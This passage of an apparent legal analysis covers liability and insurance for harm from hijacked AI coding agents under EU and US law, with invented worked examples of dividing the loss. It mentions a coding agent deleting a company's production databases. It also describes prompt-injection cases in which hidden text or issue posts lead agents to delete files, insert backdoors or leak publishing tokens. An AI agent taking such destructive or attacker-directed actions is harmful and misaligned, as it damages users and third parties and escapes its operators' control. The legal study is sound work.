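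| What happens after a hijack | Covered by the Directive if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|
| Malicious code deletes a hobbyist's only copy of family photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| It deletes photos that the hobbyist can restore free from a backup | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |
| It ruins a laptop that a freelancer also uses at home | Yes |
| It deletes the freelancer's client files | No, because the data are professional |
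| It makes medical software fail and a patient is injured | Yes |
| It leaks a customer's passwords | No, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| A company spends a week removing a backdoor | No, because the company is not a natural person and its loss is purely financial |

A customer whose personal data leaks may have a claim under the EU's data protection law instead. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation does not escape liability under that law merely because outsiders broke in, and that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage.

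A business that loses money to a backdoor has no claim under the Directive, however serious the defect. This excludes the typical victim of a hijacked agent, because most people who use coding agents do so for work and most of the software they write ends up with other businesses. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) cite the risk of too many lawsuits to justify excluding professional data. Another justification is that businesses can insure themselves and negotiate contracts, but this is weak for a small company on an agent vendor's standard terms and weaker still for a freelancer who has lost a month's work.

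The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have given businesses as well as individuals some help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It would not have created strict liability or removed national limits on claims for financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business must therefore prove fault and causation under each country's ordinary rules.

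### Which product, and which manufacturer

A hijacking can involve two defective products, the coding agent and the software it altered. The agent's user would normally bring a claim over the agent. A downstream user could bring a claim over either, but the defect would be easier to show in the altered software, since hardly anyone would dispute that a program with a backdoor is unsafe.

A company that sells software written with a coding agent is the manufacturer of a defective product if the agent is hijacked and the company publishes the resulting code. Careful review of the agent's work would be a good defence to a negligence claim, but it is no defence to a strict liability claim.

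A company whose publishing token was stolen is in a better position. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, and the recitals extend this defence to a product that someone else caused to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. Cline could have used this defence for the release of 17 February if the new rules had applied then and the release had caused harm they cover. A victim who already had Cline installed might answer that the real defect was an update system that accepted a token the company thought it had revoked. No court has decided which argument is better.

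Defendants may also rely on recital 13, which treats "the mere source code of software" as information rather than a product. Many packages, including most on npm, reach users as source code. But the recital also refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", so the defence should fail once somebody has run the package. It would be more useful to someone who had only posted code for others to read.

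The vendor of a defective agent is also liable for the components that it integrated or agreed to have integrated. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model is therefore liable for defects in the model. The victim can also sue the model developer, and each company is liable for the whole amount. The model developer has a defence if the problem lay in the agent's design, for example because the vendor's harness gave the model access to secrets that it didn't need.

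A manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. A vendor whose agent lets users connect any tool is therefore probably not responsible for a defect in a third party's tool, although the agent could still be defective because it trusts whatever connected tools send it.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also seek compensation from its EU importer or authorised representative. Distributors and some online platforms become liable if they can't identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked.

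### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, not what the victim expected. A court considers the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, the expected effect of other products connected to it, any ability to learn after sale, and the security requirements that apply to it.

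Two of these points are particularly relevant to agents. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, so a vendor gains little by arguing that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour. Warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so stating that no system is immune to prompt injection helps a vendor much less here than it can in a negligence case.

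Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update or a missing security update and the product is still under their control. Being able to send updates counts as control, and vendors of coding agents nearly always can. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that leaves a known vulnerability open risks liability for the resulting damage.

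### Prompt injection as a defect

Nobody knows how to build a language model that can't be hijacked, so vendors will argue that the public isn't entitled to expect one. Courts have faced this argument about other products under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which had almost the same basic test as its 2024 replacement.

In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral water bottle that had exploded and injured a child, apparently because of a hairline crack. It held that the bottle was defective even if no available inspection could have found the crack, because people expect bottles not to burst. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court reached a similar result for patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no test for it. The judge held that it was irrelevant whether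 anyone could have avoided the infections, because the public expected clean blood and had not accepted the risk.

Both courts also rejected the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The new Directive keeps a version of this defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered but not known defects that nobody can remove. Vendors publish the success rates of attacks on their own models, so they can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness. EU member states can also exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so, while Germany keeps it for most products.

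Vendors can reasonably reply that one bad bottle in a large batch differs from all the others, whereas every coding agent can be hijacked to some extent. If that alone is a defect, every agent on the market is defective, and the test no longer separates careful designs from reckless ones. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another English judge disagreed with parts of the blood decision. He held that no medicine or implant is completely safe, and that a court may consider whether a safer design was practicable. Unlike the patients who received infected blood, the public has also had years of warnings about prompt injection.

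This last argument is stronger against a developer who chose to use an agent than against someone who lost photos because of a program that an agent helped write. That person may never have heard of prompt injection and accepted no risk from it.

A claimant can argue that the vendor let a hijacked model do too much, which is easier to show than that the model should have been impossible to hijack. For example, the Anthropic workflow isolated secrets from the agent's command tool but not from its file-reading tool, a gap that Anthropic was able to fix within a week. The fix alone would not prove the case, because a better version does not by itself make the older one defective. But when a vendor builds a protection, users are surely entitled to expect it to cover the obvious routes. A user whose agent was hijacked despite tight default permissions, and who lost only what the task required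 the agent to handle, would have to rely on the German bottle and infected blood cases.

### Proving the claim

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier, and they are probably the Directive's most useful feature for people harmed by AI systems.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents and explain technical material clearly, although courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. An agent vendor that withholds the transcript of a hijacked session therefore risks having its product presumed defective.

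The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if a downstream user sues the agent vendor and only the operator has the transcript, national law determines whether the operator must hand it over. A defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. If the claimant is the operator, the vendor can ask for the operator's logs, which may show that it approved the harmful command.

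Courts also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, they presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, such as having to explain the inner workings of an AI system (recital 48), the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Rerunning a session with and without the suspect text could be enough to show this, even if it could not identify the exact cause.

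Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, and member states will apply them differently. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". This may conflict with the Directive, which generally bars member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

A court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Copies of one version of an agent are identical, so one successful claim could help everyone else who used that version with the same settings.

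### The attacker's act

A vendor can try to blame the attacker in a negligence case, but doing so is little help under the Directive. Article 13 provides that a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Suppose a hobbyist asks a coding agent to follow a project's setup guide. Hidden text in the guide hijacks the agent, which deletes the hobbyist's only copies of recordings that cost €2,000 to restore. If a court finds the agent defective, the vendor owes the full €2,000, even if the attacker is far more to blame. The vendor may then try to recover the money from the attacker, but bears the loss if the attacker can't be found. A project maintainer's carelessness in leaving the hidden text in place doesn't reduce the hobbyist's compensation either,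 because the maintainer is also a third party.

The hobbyist's own carelessness can reduce the vendor's liability, possibly to nothing. Recital 55 of the EU Product Liability Directive gives the example of a victim who negligently fails to install an update, and a court might treat someone who switched off every approval prompt similarly. But foreseeable use includes some misuse, so a vendor can't assume that a user who clicks "approve" too quickly will bear the loss.

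These rules apply only if the product is defective. If the agent was as safe as the public could expect and an attacker still hijacked it, the vendor is not liable under the Directive.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which also governs open-source stewards, sets duties that regulators enforce, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of digital products will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings, limit the damage an incident can do, and take care when choosing third-party components. They must also handle vulnerabilities and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a typical coding agent, these duties cover both the program on the user's machine and any of the vendor's servers that it needs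 to work.

The duty to report began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Cline published its advisory, which didn't mention an AI agent, before the duty began. The EU wrote the rule for events like the malicious extension on Cursor's marketplace in October, after the duty had taken effect.

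The Act is less clear about prompt injection. It defines a vulnerability to include any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a language model's difficulty with hostile text fits that definition fairly well. On a literal reading, manufacturers could then have to report every confirmed criminal hijacking of an agent. From December 2027, they must also supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a strict reading of that rule would ban coding agents. Regulators are unlikely to read it that strictly, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and applies only "where applicable". They could more sensibly ask whether the vendor limited what a hijacked agent can reach.

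The Act can help victims claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, although it creates no general right to compensation of its own. A claimant who shows that an agent breached one of the Act's mandatory security requirements may benefit from a presumption that the agent was defective. This will matter mainly for products sold after the Act's main duties begin.

Changes to the Act so far have been minor. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed a cross-reference in the article on fines. Before the correction, the exemption for open-source stewards, and for small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour deadline, did not apply to the paragraph that sets the largest fines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, which would build on the Act's reporting platform.

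### Whether software is a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and states disagree about whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, in its 1998 volume on products, defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way to such property. Electricity can qualify, and a claimant would argue that a coding agent should too.

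US courts have traditionally distinguished things that perform a function from things that only provide information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court rejected a claim over an algorithm that estimated whether defendants were safe to release before trial, brought after a released man was accused of murder. The court held that the algorithm was neither tangible nor distributed like a product, and that its output was closer to information.

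More recent decisions consider each feature separately. In 2023, the federal judge handling lawsuits over social media addiction examined individual functions, such as parental controls, and refused to decide whether an entire platform was a product. She allowed some of the product liability claims to continue.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended this reasoning to AI chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with characters on the company's app for months, killed himself. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

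A victim of a hijacked coding agent has a stronger case than Garcia had, because the agent causes harm by running commands and changing files rather than by persuading anyone. A defendant would therefore struggle to present the case as one about ideas. Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google helped to integrate its models into the app. Similar reasoning could support a claim against a model developer that works closely with an agent vendor.

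The ruling is still weak authority. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury or an appeals court. Other families have brought similar product claims against OpenAI, starting with *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. These cases concern deaths and psychological harm, which product liability law has always compensated more readily than lost working time.

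### American tests for a defective design

Even if a coding agent is a product, American claimants usually face a harder test than European ones. Courts in some states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts in many others compare the design's risks with its benefits, and the Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California uses both tests, but limits the consumer-expectations test to products that people understand from everyday experience. Under California's risk-benefit test, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

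The lack of a fix for prompt injection is a much stronger defence in the United States than in the European Union. American claimants can't point to an alternative model that is immune, because none exists, so they have to propose a better harness or narrower permissions.

Choi and colleagues' experiments with forged data show how difficult this can be. The strictest defence stopped every attack but more than halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so a jury might well call it unreasonable for a general-purpose agent. The lighter defence barely affected ordinary work but lowered the attack success rate only from 49% to 28.7%, so it would have stopped about 41% of the attacks that succeeded without it (20.3 ÷ 49). That is too low, because a claimant normally has to show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A claimant would do better to propose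 a precaution that would certainly have blocked the attack in question, such as keeping publishing credentials out of the agent's reach.

Businesses can bring product liability claims in the United States but not under the EU Directive. The economic loss rule removes much of this advantage. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer whose turbines had damaged only themselves must rely on contract law. A company that spends a week removing a backdoor faces the same objection, unless a court accepts that the malicious code damaged its other property.

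### Congress and state law

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would resolve the dispute over whether AI is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court, including for defective design and inadequate warnings, and would let states keep stronger protections. A company that deploys an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, which could undermine the liability caps in agent vendors' standard agreements.

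The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so any new version would need another Democrat to lead it.

The White House has focused more on limiting state regulation of AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump responded in December with an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel state liability law by itself, and California's attorney general still sued OpenAI under state law in November 2026.

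In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. One of its proposals would stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which would include a hijacking. A ban on fines alone would not affect victims' claims. But if "penalising" included compensation, developers could blame the attacker for the whole loss, which the EU's Directive prevents when their product is defective.

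## Dividing the loss: a worked example

When several parties are liable for the same hijacking, a court has to decide how much each pays and who covers the share of an attacker who can't be found. American states have different rules for this, so the same findings of fault can cost a company $1.2 million in one state and more than twice as much in another.

### How courts divide a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, and a claimant who was partly careless recovers that much less. If a defendant is missing or bankrupt, the liability rule determines who bears its share. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the claimant loses any share that nobody can collect. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount the defendants owe from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than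 its share can then demand the excess from the others, a right called contribution.

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a defendant with money. The law firm Kennedys describes a California case in which Los Angeles was 22% responsible but had to pay the entire judgment because the driver who shared the blame could not. California's voters changed the law in 1986, but only for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. A defendant there can still be liable for all of a claimant's economic losses, which malicious code usually causes.

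*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026), by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, sorts the states into three groups.

| Rule | States | Who bears a share that nobody can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Pure several liability | South: Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, Tennessee. Midwest: Indiana, Kansas, Michigan. Northeast: Connecticut, Vermont. West: Alaska, Arizona, Utah, Wyoming | The claimant |
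| Pure joint and several liability | South: Alabama, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia. Northeast: Massachusetts, Rhode Island | The other defendants |
| Modified joint and several liability | The other 29 | Depends on the defendant's percentage, the type of loss or the type of claim |

Rules vary widely within the modified group. Iowa makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears at least half the fault, and then only for economic losses. Idaho keeps joint liability only for defendants who acted together or who are legally responsible for each other's conduct, so it usually works like a several liability state.

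### The invented case

Suppose a firm sells payroll software and uses a coding agent to fix reported bugs. An attacker hijacks the agent by posting an issue on the firm's public project, and the agent adds a backdoor. The firm ships the backdoor, and its business customers lose $4 million. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, who is never found; 30% to the firm for giving the agent too much access; 15% to the agent vendor for unsafe default settings; and 5% to the customers for ignoring a warning to update.

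This case and its percentages are invented. It assumes, in the customers' favor, that they have proved negligence against both companies and that the economic loss rule does not bar their claims. It leaves out legal costs and any limit on liability in the firm's contracts with its customers.

| Rule | Firm pays | Vendor pays | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, attacker counted | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | $2.2 million |
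| Several liability, attacker left out | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Joint and several liability | $2.53 million | $1.27 million | $0.2 million |
| Joint and several liability, with a $60,000 cap on what the firm can recover from the vendor | $3.74 million | $0.06 million | $0.2 million |

When the jury assigns a share of fault to the attacker, the firm owes 30% of the $4 million loss and the vendor owes 15%. The customers bear the remaining 55%, which is their own 5% plus the attacker's 50%.

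If the law leaves the attacker out, the other parties' shares, which total 50%, are scaled up to 100%. The firm's share becomes 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, the vendor's becomes 30% and the customers' becomes 10%.

The joint liability figures follow section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, from the 2000 volume on apportionment. Under that section, someone liable for failing to protect a person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" owes the attacker's share as well as their own. The firm therefore owes up to 80% ($3.2 million) and the vendor up to 65% ($2.6 million), but the customers can't collect more than $3.8 million in total. The table assumes that the two companies then split the attacker's $2 million two to one, in proportion to their own fault. The firm bears $1.2 million plus $1.33 million, and the vendor bears $0.6 million plus $0.67 million.

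Section 14 alone does not make the firm liable for the vendor's share, so the capped figure also depends on full joint and several liability and on the customers collecting all $3.8 million from the firm. The firm would normally recover $1.27 million from the vendor, but their contract limits this to a year's fees of $60,000. Under section 14 alone, the customers would have to collect the vendor's own share of $0.6 million from the vendor, and the firm would end up paying $3.14 million.

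### Whether the attacker counts

Indiana includes the attacker when dividing fault. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), a man robbed and murdered a guest at an Indianapolis motel. The motel's owner had earlier hired him without asking about his criminal record, and let him leave the job after two days with a working master key. The jury put 97% of the fault on the killer, 2% on the owner and 1% on the victim, which left the victim's family with $41,400 of a $2.07 million loss. The trial judge thought these percentages contradicted the evidence and ordered a new trial on them.

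Indiana's Supreme Court upheld that order but refused to adopt section 14. Under the state's statute, juries must consider intentional acts, and defendants can't seek contribution from each other, so the court thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the killer's share. It added that a jury may still blame a careless owner more than the criminal. The payroll firm's payment would therefore depend heavily on the percentages the jury chose. If the jury gave the firm 2% of the fault, as the Indiana jury gave the motel's owner, the firm would pay $80,000.

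The court cited decisions from Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota that take a similar approach. It also cited decisions from Florida, Kansas and Tennessee, where courts refuse to let a careless defendant reduce its share by pointing to a crime it should have guarded against. The latter three states use several liability, so courts there would probably reach the $2.4 million result for the firm.

Texas is more favourable to defendants. ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of state reforms from a group that campaigns for them, puts the threshold for joint liability at 51%, above the firm's 30%. According to CCSB's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party*, a defendant can also assign fault to an unknown criminal, but must plead enough facts to support the claim that a crime occurred. A firm in Texas that kept its agent's transcript could therefore cut its bill from $2.4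 million to $1.2 million.

California is the most important state for joint liability because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Since the customers' losses are economic, California should let them collect the full $3.8 million from either company, as should Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia also have pure joint liability, but they generally bar a negligence claim by anyone who was even slightly careless, so the customers' 5% share of the fault could leave them with nothing.

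Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, objects to counting the attacker where liability is several, because a duty to guard against crime is worth little if the crime itself removes most of the liability for breaching it. The payroll case supports this objection. If the agent had written the same harmful code by mistake, with no attacker involved, only the firm and the vendor would share the liability, and the firm would owe $2.4 million instead of $1.2 million for the same careless permissions. The usual reply is that nobody should pay for more than their fair share of a loss, but that only shifts the unfairness to the customers, who did less wrong than either company and would bear $2.2 million.

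### Whether section 14 fits a hijacking

Bublick describes an example from the Restatement that shows a limit of Section 14. A driver deliberately rams another car, and a defective airbag fails to open. The carmaker does not owe the driver's share, because airbags are meant for crashes in general, not deliberate attacks in particular. An agent vendor could similarly argue that its default permissions were unsafe because agents make many kinds of mistakes, and that hijacking was only one of the dangers. This argument is weak when the vendor's fault was letting strangers start an agent with powerful tools, since the main reason to keep strangers out is that some of them are hostile.

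This argument is weaker for the firm. In *In re Sonic Corp*, a data breach case, a federal court held that Sonic had a duty to guard against hackers because its own acts had created the risk. The court rejected Sonic's argument that it had no duty because its point-of-sale vendor was to blame. The payroll firm might make a similar argument about the agent vendor.

The Restatement also allows courts to use different rules for purely financial losses, and the customers' $4 million is probably this kind of loss. Section 14 is therefore a good guide to what a court might think fair, but the customers would be safer relying on a state's general rule of joint liability.

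### What the cap does

The vendor's cap raises the firm's bill by about $1.2 million and doesn't change what the customers receive. It has this effect only because the customers collected from the firm. They never agreed to the vendor's terms, so they could collect the $3.8 million from the vendor instead. The vendor would then claim $2.53 million from the firm, and the cap would be irrelevant. But if the vendor's contract also requires the firm to indemnify the vendor against the customers' claims, the firm could end up paying the entire $3.8 million.

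New York's highest court considered a similar problem in *Sommer v. Federal Signal*, the fire-alarm case. Tenants had sued the building's owner, who sought contribution from the alarm company. Judge Kaye held that because the owner had signed a contract limiting the company's liability, it could get contribution only if the company had been grossly negligent. Other defendants sued by the owner had not signed that contract, so they needed to prove only ordinary negligence. By the same reasoning, a code host that paid more than its share of the payroll customers' loss could seek full contribution from the agent vendor, but the firm could not.

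A firm that settles early may also struggle to recover its money. Zoll Services settled a class action over a data breach, and a federal appeals court later held that the software company Barracuda Networks was not liable for the breach, according to ThreatCluster's *1st Circuit Rules on Downstream Liability in Data Breach Case*.

### What insurance pays

Whether an insurer pays the firm's share depends on which policies the firm bought. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation. Cyber insurance usually pays for investigating an attack and restoring systems, and often for claims over stolen data. Professional liability insurance covers claims that a company's faulty work cost a client money, so it is the best match for most of the customers' $4 million.

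A hijacking may not fit clearly under any one of these policies. Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss that involve different policies, including a data breach and a defective output that harms someone else. The payroll backdoor could be both. In their report, they did not say which policy should pay for each loss, which doesn't help a customer but probably reflects the uncertainty accurately.

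Cyber policies often require unauthorised access, and an insurer could point out that the agent had permission to do everything it did. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents have made that definition uncertain again. A firm whose agent was hijacked can show its insurer an outside attacker. PocketOS Software may not have had one in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted its production databases. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses that incident to raise the same problem with requiring unauthorised access.

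Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, filed exclusions for generative AI with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI.

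These exclusions would make little difference to the payroll firm, because its general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered the customers' financial losses anyway. Exclusions in professional liability policies are a much bigger threat. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to these policies too, and that most clients haven't checked their cover. According to the blog Smart Insurance AI (2026), the insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising out of AI.

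American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could say that a backdoor written by an agent plainly falls under the exclusion. The firm would answer that the loss arose out of a crime and that the agent was only the tool. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. The law firm Fenwick compares the situation to the early years of cyber risk, when older policies neither included nor excluded hacking. Insurers then excluded it and sold separate cover, and they are starting to do the same for AI agents. It is too early to know how many businesses have lost cover. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication.

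Even a valid policy may be too small. Suppose the payroll firm has $2 million of professional cover and its legal fees are $300,000, which such policies often deduct from the limit. The remaining $1.7 million would cover its $1.2 million share in Indiana. In California, with the vendor's cap in force, the firm would have to pay another $2.04 million itself.

### If the firm is insolvent

A small software firm might not survive that bill. The table shows what happens if the firm and its insurer pay nothing.

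| Rule | Vendor pays | Customers bear | Increase for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, attacker counted | $0.6 million | $3.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Several liability, attacker left out | $1.2 million | $2.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Section 14 alone | $2.6 million | $1.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Full joint and several liability | $3.8 million | $0.2 million | None |

Leaving the attacker out protects customers well while the firm has money, but much less once it fails. Full joint liability protects them completely, but it makes a vendor with 15% of the fault pay 95% of the loss. The vendor could still claim a contribution from the firm, but only alongside the firm's other creditors.

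Some rules fall in between. Arkansas generally uses several liability, except when one defendant is insolvent and another is more than 10% at fault, which could increase the vendor's share. The Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, a 2002 model law that Bublick prefers to the Restatement, lets a court reassign a share that nobody can reasonably collect. If the attacker is assigned no share, the firm's uncollectible share would be $2.4 million. If the court divided it between the vendor and the customers by fault, three to one, the vendor would pay $3 million in total and the customers would bear $1 million. That seems fairer than most results in the table, because everyone else who was careless covers part of what the firm can't pay.

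If the firm becomes insolvent, customers who win a judgment may still be able to collect from its insurer, up to the policy limit, because liability policies commonly provide that the policyholder's bankruptcy does not release the insurer. But cyber and professional policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the firm closes and stops paying premiums before a customer finds the backdoor, that customer's claim may not be covered.

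The customers may have their own cyber insurance, and some policies cover losses caused by a supplier's failure. After paying, the insurer could usually take over the customers' claim. With the attacker missing and the firm bankrupt, it would sue the agent vendor.

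## Proposals for who should bear the loss

In the payroll example, who finally paid depended largely on which company was solvent and which state's law applied. Neither is a good reason to make someone pay. Scholars and legislators have proposed clearer rules for AI agents, but few had prompt injection in mind, so the Cline release is a useful test of their proposals. The test assumes that the npm token leaked through the hijacked triage agent, which is likely but unproven, and that people who installed the compromised version could claim for the hours they spent cleaning their machines.

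### The party that can avoid the harm most cheaply

Many proposals draw on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. It can do this by placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

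*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this argument to AI agents. Users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect, and those who can tell often can't change how it works. This favours making the provider liable. Providers resist because they can't predict how customers will use their agents, so they can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian propose that legislators and courts first settle who is liable, and that providers and customers can then redistribute the risk by contract.

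That solution follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law makes liable. The solution works for a vendor and its customers, but it doesn't help the people who installed Cline's release, because they had no contract with Anthropic and no chance to bargain with it.

Calabresi's test is hard to apply to hijackings because different parties can take different precautions cheaply. Suppose 1,000 customers use an agent, and each customer's use causes other people an expected loss of $2,000 a year. The vendor could introduce a safer default for $200,000, which would reduce that loss by $1,000 per customer. Each customer could spend $100 to move a publishing credential out of the agent's reach, which would reduce the loss by another $600. The vendor can't move the credentials for them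 without inspecting every project.

| Who pays for the harm | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | Safer default | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Customers only | Credentials moved | $100,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Each, if it omits its own precaution | Both | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |

In this invented example, where the vendor and its customers don't bargain, making one side pay for everything costs society at least $500,000 a year more than holding each side liable for its own omission. Negligence law is already meant to produce the cheaper result. Strict liability can also produce it if a vendor that compensates a victim can recover part of the money from a careless customer.

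Neither side controls the attacker's text. A code host could stop strangers from posting, but open-source projects depend on strangers' bug reports. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a more practical test of who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the answer. The vendor is best placed to do this for an agent's default settings because it knows how often attacks succeed. Cline, or possibly GitHub, was best placed to do it for the cache that connected Cline's triage job to its publishing credentials.

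### Strict liability for developers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats both activities as abnormally dangerous, so it holds the people who do them strictly liable. Weil would treat the most advanced AI in much the same way.

Weil's main concern is catastrophe. A developer could never pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to cover the expected cost of a disaster. If an accident costs $1 million but the same conduct carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the developer might owe an extra $10 million. In a talk described on the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic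 AI Risk* page, Weil also proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The best argument for strict liability is that it affects what companies sell as well as how carefully they sell it. Suppose a feature that lets agents publish releases without approval is worth $2 million a year to customers but causes $3 million a year in harm, even with every reasonable precaution. A vendor liable only for carelessness might keep the feature, while a strictly liable vendor would probably drop it or charge enough to cover the harm.

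The comparison with dynamite is weaker for coding agents than for frontier models. American courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities, and programmers use coding agents every day. Even for frontier AI, Weil accepts that his proposal would significantly extend existing law. He can reply that training frontier models is uncommon because very few companies do it, even if their products are widely used. This is a reasonable argument for a catastrophe caused by a new model, but it is hard to see why it should determine who pays for the harm from a malicious npm package.

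The campaign group Future of Life Institute put a similar idea into model legislation published in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm far more serious than the Cline release, such as mass casualties from a bioweapon that AI helped to create.

### One company that answers to the victim

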